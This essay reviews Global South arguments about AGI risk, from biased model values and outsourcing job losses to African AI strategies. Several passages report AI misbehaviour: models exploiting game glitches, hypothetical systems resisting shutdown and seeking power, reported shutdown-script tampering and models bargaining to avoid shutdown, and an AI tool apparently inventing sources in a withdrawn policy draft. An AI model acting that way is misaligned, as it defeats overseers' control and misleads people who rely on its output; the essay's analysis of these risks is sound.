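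Evidence from elections is mixed. Iluobe and Selvan report that altered audio clips and automated social media accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions around Kenya's 2022 election, and that OpenAI later documented attempts to influence Ghana's presidential election with generative AI. Evidence of the attempts in Ghana does not show that they succeeded, and the Kenyan case did not require very capable AI, since it came before chatbots were widely used.

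Ireri and colleagues argue that even people who are offline are at risk, because false stories can travel from the internet to radio, text messages and conversation, where nobody can easily check them. Where groups are already hostile to each other and fact-checkers are scarce, a rumour can lead to violence before anyone corrects it. This lack of safeguards seems a firmer basis for the argument than trust, because it requires no claim about how gullible people are.

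### Whose values does the machine learn?

Developers train language models mostly on text from the internet, where some cultures are heavily over-represented. They then adjust the models by having people rate the answers, or by having another AI judge them against written principles. The people who rate the answers or write the principles bring their own assumptions. Abungu and colleagues conclude that models end up with Western values, and that highly capable AI would spread these much further because businesses and governments would use it for nearly everything. People who meet the same assumptions at school, at work and in government offices might adopt them.

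Some of the bias in popular AI models is easy to see. Sundeep Waslekar, president of the think tank Strategic Foresight Group, found South Africans angry that these models portray a successful businessman as white and are likely to portray a criminal as black. His account appears in the Jordan Times article *Ubuntu of Artificial Intelligence*, which also describes a small language model that South African developers trained on local languages, and similar efforts in India, South Korea, Brazil and Saudi Arabia.

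Training on other people's ratings could presumably shift a model's values back, since ratings seem to have shifted them in the first place. Tao and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave far more secular answers than GPT-3, and attributed the change to training on human ratings. Abungu and colleagues cite this research, which suggests that local adjustment can work, but they doubt that it can fix the problem because it is very hard to change a model once it has learned that an answer is bad. The difficulty is more about who gets to do the training. A company in California decides this for its own models, while anyone with some skill and computing power can retrain an open-weight one.

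The word "Western" may also be becoming less accurate, since many notable models are now Chinese. A ministry in Nairobi that switches from a Western model to a Chinese one might only replace one set of foreign assumptions with another.

This argument depends less on AGI than the others do. It would still apply if AI stopped improving tomorrow and people just used it more. More capable models would also give people a reason to rely on them for bigger decisions, such as what a school teaches or which patients a clinic treats first.

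### Is misalignment a special problem for poor countries?

The last argument is the most familiar outside the Global South. Highly capable AI will pursue goals that developers can't yet specify exactly. Human raters sometimes reward bad behaviour by mistake, and models have won games by exploiting glitches instead of playing well. A much more capable system with a slightly wrong goal might resist being switched off and gather resources and power, because doing so helps with almost any goal. Abungu and colleagues think this could end in mass death and possibly human extinction.

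The tampering with shutdown scripts and the hacking incidents of July 2026 have since made the early steps of this argument more credible, but the later steps remain speculative. Muggah describes tests in which models from Anthropic and Google bargained when faced with shutdown, and sensibly reads this as a sign of gaps in alignment rather than a survival instinct.

A health minister in Malawi might still ask why this is a problem for Malawi in particular, since weak courts or hospitals would make no difference if AI killed everyone. Abungu and colleagues say that mass death would be especially unjust in countries that neither built the technology nor gained much from it. That gives poor countries a strong grievance, but it doesn't by itself give them a reason to spend scarce money.

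Ireri and colleagues looked for a distinctly African form of misalignment and did not find one. They examined the parts of AI training where a model can acquire a wrong goal. The mathematics that adjusts a model to score better is the same everywhere, so a model that cheats its scoring system will do so in Africa as readily as elsewhere. African developers also use the same model designs as everyone else. The data do differ, because African languages and circumstances are rare in training sets. But a model that behaves badly in unfamiliar conditions has a general flaw, which may appear in Africa or elsewhere.

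The paper deserves credit for reporting no uniquely African threat, since finding one would have made its case much easier. The finding also points to a better answer for the minister in Malawi. A developer may test a model in English, in well-equipped hospitals, and miss a flaw that appears only when a nurse uses it in another language with half the equipment missing. In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and a person who is supposed to supervise an AI system can't do so when the internet connection fails. The region also has only 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of what universal health coverage requires.

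Poor countries would also find it harder to recover from a disaster short of extinction. Ireri and colleagues compare how Kenya and Britain would cope with a $200 billion loss. The loss would equal about 150% of Kenya's annual output and 20 times its foreign reserves. It would equal only 6% of Britain's output, and Britain could borrow what it needed. They therefore define a severe economic harm as a loss of 5% of a country's own GDP. For São Tomé and Príncipe, the smallest economy in Africa, that is about $40 million.

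The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a disaster such as an attack on the banks or the power grid would destroy far more wealth in Britain, which has more to lose. Poor countries have also delegated less to AI so far, which gives them some protection. Even so, a country with small reserves, few doctors and little credit recovers more slowly from losing the same share of its income.

A poor country has some reasons of its own to worry about misaligned AI causing a limited disaster, but its reasons to worry about extinction are mostly the same as everyone else's. Malawians have as much to lose from extinction as Americans do. But when everybody benefits from a safeguard, each country would rather someone else paid for it, and Malawi can fairly argue that the countries with the laboratories should pay first.

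### Versions from Latin America and South Asia

Muggah takes AGI seriously without claiming to know when or whether it will come. The paper gives forecasts ranging from the late 2020s to the middle of the century, and lists estimates of the risk that AI will cause a catastrophe. In one survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median was 5%. A group of skilled forecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.9% within 100 years. These figures cover different outcomes and periods, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they show how little agreement there is. Muggah nonetheless calls it urgent to align superintelligent systems with human values.

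Muggah's argument depends much less on local weaknesses than the paper by Abungu and colleagues does. Muggah worries that companies are about to build vulnerable models into financial markets, power grids and weapons, where a single error or attack could spread across a country's infrastructure in minutes. This danger grows as an economy becomes more connected, so the argument suits Brazil, with its large banks and national power grid, better than one about failing states would. But it applies just as well to Germany, and Muggah offers little that is specific to Latin America beyond Brazil's ambition to set an example in regulation.

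*A Race Against Time* (Abeyagoonasekera, 2025), a commentary for the South Asia Foresight Network, starts from war, as Israel and Iran were exchanging missiles when it appeared in June 2025. Abeyagoonasekera argues that AGI will reflect the divided world that builds it, because once one bloc treats it as a weapon the others will follow, and that countries with no part in building it will have to live with the result. This gives poor countries a reason to care about relations between the great powers even if every AI system works as intended.

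The commentary is much less careful about timing than Muggah's paper. It says flatly that AGI is coming, and relies on the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, who benefit if investors believe it. It names no South Asian country, and its proposals come from Jerome Glenn, who runs a think tank in Washington. It shows that someone writing for a South Asian audience shares the worry, but does not explain why Sri Lanka or Bangladesh should worry more than any other country.

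### Ubuntu and people not yet born

Some writers appeal to ethical traditions instead of local weaknesses. The one they mention most is Ubuntu, a southern African ethic often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons". It holds that people become fully human through their relations with others, and so have duties to care for them and seek harmony.

Waslekar applies this idea to existential risk. If advanced AI devastates humanity, he argues, everyone suffers, and a person who exists only through others cannot survive either. He adds that South Africa's history fits this view, because the country ended apartheid and voluntarily gave up its nuclear weapons. By his account, almost 300 expert groups sent South Africa suggestions when it hosted the G20 in 2025, but those on AI covered only inclusion and access to technology.

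Ubuntu adds little to the case for preventing extinction, though, because even a complete egoist would want to avoid a disaster that kills everyone. It matters more for disasters that people could expect to escape. If an AI system endangered only people on another continent, someone who took Ubuntu seriously would still have to care, even though an egoist might not. That obligation applies at least as much to the countries that build AI as to those that import it.

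Duties to future generations are more relevant, because extinction would also prevent later generations from existing. Abungu and colleagues say that many communities in the Global South value care for future generations, though their only example is from a 1955 work on southern Africa. Nyamudo, a philosopher at the University of South Africa, offers a fuller argument in *Moral Duties Towards Future Generations* (2026). Nyamudo holds that people not yet born have dignity because they belong to the community and already influence what it does. Governments also cannot postpone their duties to these people until today's crises are over, Nyamudo argues, because those crises may never end, and even the wealthy United States has not ended poverty.

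This is a good reply to a minister who says that the future can wait. But Nyamudo is writing about land, housing and food for people who will exist, and extinction would mean that they never do. It isn't obvious that anyone can wrong people who are never born. Nyamudo cites the philosopher Kevin Behrens, whose view may be a better answer to this problem. Behrens holds that land belongs to all generations, and that gratitude to one's ancestors requires passing on an environment that can meet basic needs. At least part of that duty is owed to the ancestors, who did exist, and a generation that let humanity end would have failed them.

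Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, argues that Ubuntu's principles are too vague to guide AI policy and questions whether Ubuntu represents such a diverse continent. Of the five national AI strategies Yilma examined, only Benin's drew on Ubuntu, and only indirectly. Scholars who apply Ubuntu to AI have often focused on issues other than superintelligence. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), for example, describes proposals to treat data as a shared resource and to stop foreign companies from extracting it.

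A government that accepted Nyamudo's whole argument might still spend nothing on AGI, because Nyamudo thinks the way to avoid passing destitution on to future South Africans is to deal with it now, starting with affordable land and decent housing in the townships.

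## Could AGI close the usual routes out of poverty?

The countries that have escaped poverty fastest over the past half-century mostly earned their money by selling cheap labour to richer ones. Abungu and colleagues list lost export income among the dangers of highly capable AI. Economists have worked out how this could happen, and it is one of the few worries about AGI that researchers can already partly test with employment figures.

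### Selling cheap labour

The economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) write in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that factory exports are the one development model that has proved enormously successful over the past fifty years. A country with low wages makes simple goods, such as clothes, for foreign buyers. The factories employ people with little schooling, bring in foreign currency and tax revenue, and teach managers and engineers how to make more complex goods. Advisers once told South Korea to stick to growing rice, which was what it did best at the time, but the government built factories because it saw that no country had ever become rich by growing rice.

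Industrialisation was already becoming a harder route out of poverty before chatbots existed. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) cites research by the economist Dani Rodrik, who found that globalisation and labour-saving machines have both contributed to a decline of industry in recent decades. Many poorer countries now have to move into services before they have built much industry.

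Some of those services can be exported. In the World Bank case study *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?*, Bjurman Bergman and Wang (2025) report that worldwide exports of services delivered over the internet or by phone quadrupled from 2005 to 2023, to $4.25 trillion. Developing countries had about a quarter of this trade. According to CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat*, outsourcing employs nearly 6 million people in India and generates about 7% of GDP, while in the Philippines it employs nearly 2 million and generates more than 8%. But the 44 least developed countries together had only 0.2% of worldwide exports of digitally delivered services in 2023. Automating these services would do them little harm today, but it could keep them from building an export industry like India's.

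### How progress can make a country poorer

Economists call a technology labour-saving if employers want less labour than before at current wages. Wages then have to fall before everyone finds work again. For a rich country this is a problem of distribution, since some of its people lose and others gain. A country that mainly sells labour has a bigger problem, because its terms of trade (the price of its exports compared with the price of its imports) get worse. If the price of an hour of sewing or call-answering falls by a third, the country has to sell 50% more hours to buy the same food and fuel.

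Korinek and Stiglitz show this with a simple model in which a poor country exports labour-intensive goods, and rich countries combine them with capital to make everything people consume:

Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is world output, K is capital (including the skills of educated workers), L is unskilled labour, and α is the share of income that goes to capital. The rest goes to unskilled labour, so the wage is (1−α)Y/L. That wage is also the poor country's terms of trade, because it sells only labour.

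Automation raises α. Output grows, which pulls wages up, but labour gets a smaller share of it, which pushes them down. The second effect is stronger unless capital is very abundant. In the model, wages fall whenever K/L is below e^(1/(1−α)).

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that automation raises α from 0.40 to 0.45 and that there are three units of capital for every unit of labour. World output rises by almost 6%, but labour's share falls from 60% to 55%, and wages fall by about 3%. With eight units of capital per unit of labour, output would rise by 11% and wages by nearly 2%. The same automation can therefore raise or lower wages, depending on how much capital there is per unit of labour.

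Higher profits also lead people to invest more, and the extra capital raises wages again. Korinek and Stiglitz find that if capital and labour are the only inputs to production, workers normally gain in the long run. If production also needs something scarce that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, its owners may take the gains and leave workers permanently worse off. Highly skilled workers could do the same to unskilled ones. The pessimistic result is therefore possible but not inevitable.

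When a machine can fully replace a worker, its price caps the wage, because nobody pays a person $5 for work that a machine does for $1. AGI would be an extreme case because, by most definitions, it could do nearly any job people now do remotely through a computer, which would threaten the whole service route at once. Replacing factory workers would also require cheap and capable robots. Korinek and Stiglitz discuss a future in which unskilled work no longer pays enough to live on, and argue that even a 10% chance of significant labour-saving progress would be reason enough to prepare.

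The gains, meanwhile, would probably go to a few places. AI is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, so one company can serve the whole world, and the data it collects help it stay ahead of competitors. Korinek and Stiglitz expect this to produce "superstar" countries as well as superstar companies. (They think China may be among the winners, since it no longer depends on cheap labour.)

The world would still be richer, so the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Within one country, a government can arrange this with taxes. But nobody can tax a company in California on behalf of call-centre workers in Manila, and American voters have no legal duty to those workers. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that governments would have the will to make such transfers even if a system for them existed.

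### An illustration with $10 billion

Imagine a country that earns $10 billion a year from offshored services, all of which counts as income for its people. The following assumptions are invented:

- AI can do half of the work, at a fifth of the price.
- Foreign clients order the same amount of service as before.
- People who lose their jobs find others that pay 40% as much.
- Cheap AI is worth $1.5 billion a year to the country's own businesses and households, after they have paid for it.

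Clients stop paying the country $5 billion. They pay $1 billion of this to AI companies and keep $4 billion. The table shows the effect on the country, and what would happen if AI could do only a fifth of the work.

| | AI does half the work | AI does a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Export income lost | −$5.0 billion | −$2.0 billion |
| Earned in new jobs | +$2.0 billion | +$0.8 billion |
| Gain from cheap AI at home | +$1.5 billion | +$1.5 billion |
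| Net result | −$1.5 billion | +$0.3 billion |

With these numbers, the country gains as long as AI takes over less than a quarter of the work. If AI takes over half, the clients' savings would be more than twice the country's loss, but nothing obliges the clients to share them. The workers could keep their jobs only by accepting a fifth of their old pay.

The assumption about demand is probably the most questionable. When AI does half the work, the whole service becomes 40% cheaper, and clients may well order more of it. They would have to order twice as much for the human half to bring in $10 billion again. That is possible, but it seems unlikely for work such as handling complaints about late parcels.

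Export figures also overstate how much some countries gain from this work. Foreign companies own most of the Philippine call-centre industry and take profits home, so the country would lose less than its export figure if AGI replaced the work.

### What has happened in the outsourcing economies?

Hiring in India's IT industry has fallen sharply. *The great IT reset* (Singh, 2026) cites figures from the industry association Nasscom showing that the industry grew by 445,000 workers in the year to March 2022 but only 135,000 in the year to March 2026. Recruitment of first-time workers fell from about 380,000 a year to 180,000. Amar Ujala's *IT सेक्टर में एआई का असर* reports that six of the largest firms employed 3% fewer people in October 2026 than a year earlier, mainly because 92,000 people left and the firms hired only 68,000.

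These counts can't show how much of the fall is due to AI. The comparison starts from a hiring boom, when many firms took on too many people, and The New Indian Express' *India's IT sector faces job cuts as firms rebuild for AI* also lists weak demand and competition from cheaper countries as causes.

But the industry's income hasn't fallen. *Upskill or risk losing job* (Das, 2025) put its size at $282 billion in mid-2025, and by November 2026 it was $315 billion. A World Bank (2026) presentation describes a similar pattern in South Asian business outsourcing, where exports surged and younger, fairly skilled workers lost jobs as AI was rapidly adopted. So far India seems to be earning more with fewer new workers, which is a serious problem for its graduates but not yet the loss of export income that Korinek and Stiglitz describe.

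That could change when contracts come up for renewal. Mukherjee notes in *How the AI shake-up of India’s tech sector has begun* that dollar revenue at the five biggest software exporters had grown by less than 3% for ten quarters in a row, after two decades of double-digit growth. Mukherjee expects that a client that now pays for 2,000 software testers will soon ask for 500 testers and AI, at a much lower price.

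Two research designs come closer to isolating the effect of AI. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* compares job advertisements from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, both in occupations that overlap a lot with generative AI's abilities and in those that don't. Demand for call-centre agents fell by 24% relative to demand for machine operators. There was no such drop for lawyers or teachers, whose work also overlaps with what AI can do but still needs a person's judgement. One would expect this pattern if AI were the cause, but the comparison would also pick up anything else that hit call centres and software firms after 2022.

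Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, got around this problem by using the dates when companies were due to review their contracts. They studied 5,414 multinational companies that already stored their code with GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, when it began selling companies an AI coding assistant called Copilot in January 2023. Each company's review date was fixed before Copilot existed. Companies with early dates tended to buy Copilot earlier, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans, so the researchers could compare them with companies still waiting for a review.

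One year after the review date, companies that had adopted Copilot because of it were hiring about 39 technical workers a quarter instead of 55, a drop of 29%. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced engineers held up and departures did not increase. The companies had their headquarters in the Americas and Europe, and India was their main offshore base. Raymond and Dillon found no shift towards India, although Copilot might have made Indian engineers more attractive by helping them learn a client's code remotely. Hiring in India seems to have slowed slightly more than at headquarters, but the difference is uncertain.

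They also estimate that wider slumps in particular occupations explain at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022. If the same is true in South Asia, the World Bank's comparison overstates the effect of AI. But Raymond and Dillon's data end in June 2025, when Copilot mostly suggested code and answered questions. Companies now use agents that can complete whole programming tasks, so the effect may well have grown.

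Freelancers had less time to adjust because they sell single tasks, which AI can take over before it can take over whole jobs. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi freelancers, cites research by Demirci and colleagues on a leading freelance platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs that AI could easily do had fallen by 21% relative to posts for more manual work.

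Advertisements for jobs in Philippine business outsourcing had dropped to less than half their late-2022 level by 2024, according to Bjurman Bergman and Wang. Yet the call-centre association counted 1.68 million workers in 2025, up from 1.62 million the year before, and forecast 1.73 million for 2026, as Outsource Accelerator's *Philippine BPO group says AI creates more jobs than it displaces* reports. Revenue rose by almost 7% in 2025, to $33.9 billion, according to association figures reported by Newsbytes.PH (2026). Advertisements could fall while employment grows if fewer workers leave, because many advertisements are for replacements. Some firms say that AI training tools have made new recruits less likely to quit.

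The association has an interest in sounding confident, and unions dispute its account. They say employers have put thousands of workers on unpaid "floating status", meaning they are still employed but have no work, according to Nearshore Americas. In July 2026 the wider outsourcing industry cut its targets for 2028 because of AI and foreign competition, and it now expects between 1.85 and 2.14 million workers, as reported in BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026). It already had 1.82 million in October 2024, so even in its bad scenario employment would stay roughly flat.

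The Philippines has few other services to fall back on. Call centres and similar contact services provided 89% of the industry's jobs in 2024, according to AMRO, a regional economic research office. Some firms told Bjurman Bergman and Wang that AI would take over up to half of simple calls within three years. AI can also move work from one poor country to another. Philippine agents' neutral English accent has long given them an advantage, but software can now give the same accent to workers in countries with lower wages.

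In Kenya the danger so far has been dependence on a few customers. President William Ruto has promised a million jobs through digital services and counted on outsourcing firms such as Sama to help provide them, according to Fairwork (2025), a research project on working conditions. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta was ending a contract for content and data labelling (TechCabal, *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*, 2026). There is no evidence that AI replaced them. But Korinek and Stiglitz, who had suggested labelling images for AI as one of the few new services poor countries could export, warned that work that is easy to outsource may also be easy to automate.

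### The optimistic case

Most people in poor countries have never worked for a foreign client, and AI might help them more than it hurts outsourcing. In *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), the World Bank argued that AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. The Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in rich ones. But the technology could make 16.2% of jobs in developing economies meaningfully more productive, almost as many as the 18.7% in rich countries, according to MyJoyOnline's summary of the report.

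The reasoning is that poor countries are short of expertise, which AI can supply at low cost. In a village without a doctor, a nurse with a good medical model could recognise more illnesses. A teacher with 60 pupils could use AI to give each of them exercises at the right level. Korinek and Stiglitz are pessimistic about exports, but they expect large gains in farming from software that advises on crops, soil and weather, and from online markets that let small farmers bypass middlemen. Someone has to adapt these tools to local conditions, but the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) emphasises that countries don't need to build their own giant models.

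Some evidence suggests that AI helps less experienced people most. In one study of customer-support agents, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average, with the largest gains among newer workers. That is encouraging for a country with many newly trained nurses, but it doesn't guarantee that beginners will find jobs. Raymond and Dillon found that companies with an AI assistant hired fewer of them.

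Better health care and schooling would be worth having even if they earned no foreign currency. But a country still needs foreign currency to import fuel, medicine and AI, and services for its own people bring in little of it. So the optimists and the pessimists can both be right, as in the example above, where the country gained $1.5 billion at home and still ended up poorer.

Optimists also expect change to be slow. Bjurman Bergman and Wang point out that electricity and the internet spread slowly through the economy because companies had to reorganise around them. Philippine call centres say their clients' old computer systems and poor data are the main obstacle to using AI. Radiology is a popular example of a false alarm. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that machines would replace radiologists, but the number in the United States has since risen by 10%, an economist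 told Fortune (2026).

The effect on exports, however, depends on how quickly foreign clients adopt AI. An insurance company in Ohio can switch to AI while clinics in Kenya are still waiting for reliable electricity, in which case Kenya would lose export work before it benefits from AI. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report* (2025) found adoption rising in middle-income countries but still very limited in low-income ones.

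Physical work offers better protection. Farming, building and cooking need hands, and robots can't yet do most of this work cheaply in a field or a crowded market. Only about 22% of jobs in South Asia overlap much with what generative AI can do, and just 7% of jobs both overlap this much and leave little need for a human. But those 22% of jobs account for 42% of all wages, and they are the jobs that farmers hope their children will get. A country can be safe from automation largely because most of its people are still poor. Estimates made for generative AI are also a poor guide to the effects of AGI combined with good robots.

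### Losing out without being replaced

A farmer or street trader whose work no machine can do might still lose from AI, according to the "invisibility hypothesis" that Lechuga López and Lara proposed in March 2026. They expect AI systems to make more and more of the decisions about who gets credit, insurance, contracts and public support. These systems depend on records they can check. A person is "economically invisible" if a system cannot reliably verify who they are, what they buy and sell, how good their work is or how risky it would be to lend to them.

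An automated lender could refuse a loan to a woman who has sold vegetables for twenty years and always repaid what she borrowed, because she deals only in cash and it has no record of her. A lender who knows the market would trust her. Without the loan she can't expand or register her business, so she produces no records and the next system refuses her too. She is excluded even though her work is as useful as before and nothing has replaced her. Lechuga López and Lara think this could happen well before full automation, whereas office workers in highly digitised firms are more likely to lose their jobs to AI directly.

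Lechuga López and Lara describe three futures. In the best one, expert knowledge becomes so cheap that it no longer matters where someone is born, and AI also helps governments to work better and with less corruption. In the worst, a few regions or people with AGI no longer need anyone else as workers or customers. Colonial powers needed the people they exploited, but an economy run by AGI might need only the land and minerals. People with no labour or business to withhold would also have no political leverage. In the third future, which they consider the most plausible, existing inequalities grow slowly. Rich and well-connected people in poor countries would do well, while informal workers would gradually lose access to credit and markets, without any sudden crisis that might force governments to respond.

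The paper is conceptual, with no data on who gets loans or contracts and no test of the hypothesis, so it is best read as describing a possible effect to look for. Informal workers had trouble borrowing long before AI, because banks ask for payslips and property deeds. To blame AI, researchers would have to show that people without records were more likely to lose access to loans or insurance after lenders or insurers automated their decisions than similar people whose lenders or insurers had not.

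Korinek and Stiglitz note that governments have always struggled to track taxi drivers' earnings but can see them once the drivers work through an app. The same records could help a driver get a first loan. Street traders in India may have more of their transactions recorded than those in countries that still rely mainly on cash, because of India's digital identity and payment systems.

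## Do warnings about AGI distract from harms happening now?

A government may employ only a handful of people who understand AI. Some critics say the AGI debate draws these people's attention away from current problems, such as automated lenders turning down street traders, and towards dangers that may never arrive. African governments have published a good deal about their priorities for AI, but have so far given AGI very little attention.

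### What official strategies put first

Ministers from across the continent adopted the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra that July, as a plan for 2025 to 2030. The strategy does not use the terms AGI, superintelligence or loss of control in its 60-odd pages. The closest it comes is a clause near the end recommending that the African Union's commission lead Africa's part in global debates about "future planetary and existential risks of AI". None of the actions listed under that recommendation specifically addresses those risks.

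The harms it does list fall into four groups. The environmental ones are carbon emissions, electronic waste and the fresh water that data centres use for cooling. A second group comes from the AI systems themselves, which may discriminate or expose personal data. The "structural" risks include lost jobs, wider gaps between men and women, and a growing divide between people with and without access to AI. The last group, risks to African values, covers hate speech, manipulated elections, unlawful surveillance and the misuse of indigenous knowledge.

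The African Union's plan has a chapter on AI safety, but it is mostly about security. It describes a safe and secure system as one where intruders can't get in, data doesn't leak, and breaches are found and fixed quickly. A model that deceived its own operators would still meet this description if nobody had broken into it. The chapter's list of threats from generative AI comes from a British government paper about risks up to 2025, the year the plan begins.

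In a few passages, the African Union goes further. It worries that military AI could wrongly predict an attack, leading each side to go on higher alert in response to the other. It proposes a regional ethics board to review plans for large AI systems that could significantly affect African societies, though an American laboratory would have little reason to submit its plans. It also recalls that in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on governments to keep AI under human control and to make this a human rights principle, which is close to what AI safety researchers want.

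By mid-2024, six African countries had stand-alone AI strategies: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. The African Union's summaries of these strategies mostly cover skills, data, start-ups and better public services, which fits what Iluobe and Selvan found. Twenty Latin American and Caribbean countries produced the Santiago Declaration in 2023 to cooperate on governing AI.

These documents share a source, the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted in 2021. The Santiago Declaration draws on it, and UNESCO gave the African Union technical support with its strategy. The Recommendation's ten principles include privacy, transparency, non-discrimination and human autonomy. Officials who use it as a template start from the concerns of 2021, which may partly explain why the documents leave out AGI. The omission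 is weak evidence that anyone considered the subject and rejected it.

South Africa used the same principles, among others, for its policy. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) sets out a vision of "inclusive economic growth, job creation, cost reduction, and a developing Africa". Its section on key concepts defines AI, machine learning and deep learning, but not AGI. According to DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the main problems the draft identified were biased algorithms, poor data governance, cyberattacks, misinformation and job losses.

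Still, the draft offered more to people worried about advanced AI than its vision suggests. The department wanted a National AI Safety Institute to develop standards and work with similar bodies abroad. It also made fairness to future generations a central principle. An "AI Insurance Superfund", modelled on the fund that compensates victims of road accidents, would have paid people harmed by AI when it was hard to say who was liable.

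SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reports that the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April 2026, after 16 days, because he had confirmed that its reference list contained fictitious sources. TechCentral's *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* says that at least six of the 67 sources were fictitious and that an AI tool probably invented them. The department first hoped to take a new version to the cabinet in November. By the end of October the date had slipped to March 2027, and the cabinet would then only be approving the draft for public comment. "We are working really under pressure," the project manager, Jeanette Morwane, says in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*.

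Meanwhile, South Africa's president had endorsed the September call for control of frontier AI, though endorsing a call takes much less work than developing a policy.

### The case that AGI is a distraction

Critics outside Africa raise this objection too. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article about how the public judges extreme risks, responds to an editorial in the British journal Nature that called for people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A committee of Britain's House of Lords has also said that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. Critics in Africa add an account of who is harmed by the distraction and who benefits from it.

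One argument that warnings about AGI distract from current harms is that too few people are available to work on both. An official who spends a week abroad discussing superintelligence can't spend it writing rules for credit scoring. If South Africa, which has more organisations working on AI than any other African country, needs a year to replace a failed policy, smaller countries can spare even fewer officials for AGI. The African Union says that most global meetings on AI take place in rich countries and are expensive to travel to, that African experts can't always follow the technical discussions, and that some of the best have emigrated.

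An essay from the Global Center on AI Governance, which runs the African Observatory on Responsible AI, argues that Africans are already part of the AI revolution, contrary to the common fear that it will pass Africa by. AI depends on children in Congo who mine minerals for digital devices and workers in Kenya who label data and moderate content. The problem, according to the essay, is that so much of this work is tedious, badly paid and often harmful. Building more advanced AI on the same terms would mean more exploitation for other people's benefit.

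Finally, the companies that talk most about AGI profit from the talk. The essay cites the journalist Karen Hao, who points out that nobody agrees on what intelligence is, so companies can choose their own measure of progress towards AGI and raise money on it. AGI may exist only as an idea, but it still affects where investment, electricity and water go. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a 2024 paper, similarly complains that rich countries' warnings of extinction attract investment "with colonial injustices as collaterals". The paper objects to ranking existential risk above everything else, though it doesn't dismiss the risk entirely.

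These points make a serious argument, and the one about labour is the hardest to answer. Making AI obey its developers would not help Kenyan data workers. It might even create more unpleasant work, since developers often pay people to label disturbing material so that models learn to avoid it.

The point about profit is weaker. A company can gain from a true warning, as a firm that sells flood defences might. Some American executives have since asked for slower development of frontier AI, which would not normally attract investors, although Chinese state media saw self-interest in that too. The essay also says that claims that human-level AI is near reflect financial interests rather than rigorous evidence. That is much harder to maintain now, given what AI agents can do.

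The Global Center on AI Governance also asks whose intelligence AI is supposed to exceed. In Zambia, for example, people consider responsibility towards others part of intelligence, while language models perform most like people from rich Western countries. A "superintelligence" that excelled at abstract reasoning might therefore seem unintelligent by Zambian standards. This is a good reason to use the word carefully, but an AI agent could still hack into a power company without being wise by anyone's standards.

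### Do the two worries really compete?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the objection into steps. Critics say that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment and gives technology executives a bigger role in policy, which distracts people from present harms. Each step could be wrong. ChatGPT's success would explain both the investment and the fear, without one having caused the other. More investment also need not mean less attention to biased software, which companies worry about too because it damages their brands.

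The same paper accepts that talk about existential risk can distract if it is very abstract, deals only with systems that don't exist, and openly plays down current harms. This is a useful test for particular warnings. The paper by Abungu and colleagues passes it fairly easily because it starts from harms that people already suffer, while a speech about machines wiping out humanity in 2050 might fail.

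Some present and future harms have the same cause. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI could add to known threats to humanity well before anyone builds AGI. Secrecy is a simpler example. If nobody outside a company can examine its model, customers of a bank that uses the model can't find out why they were refused a loan, and a government can't find out whether the model behaves differently during tests. Letting outsiders examine the model would help with both problems.

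This reply does not apply to every harm. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats it as a general rule, but work against child labour in cobalt mines does not also address misaligned models. Getting children out of the mines takes labour inspectors, and their inspections can't show whether a model resists being switched off.

Another reply is that if some countries wait, others will make the rules first. In an article for The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, a senior attorney at the country's justice ministry calls it "dangerous" for developing countries to put off the debate until they feel ready. The article's examples are all present harms. In one, a lending system refuses a loan for a funeral because Western financial habits make the expense look irresponsible. In another, an AI system reading testimony could easily miss that people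 used *gukora*, the Kinyarwanda word for "to work", to mean "to kill" during the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi.

The attorney thinks countries should confront these problems even before they address AI's threat to humanity. He or she is therefore arguing for joining the debate, and only indirectly for worrying about AGI. A country that joined could talk only about languages and loans and still be present when others discussed frontier models, though they might not listen to it.

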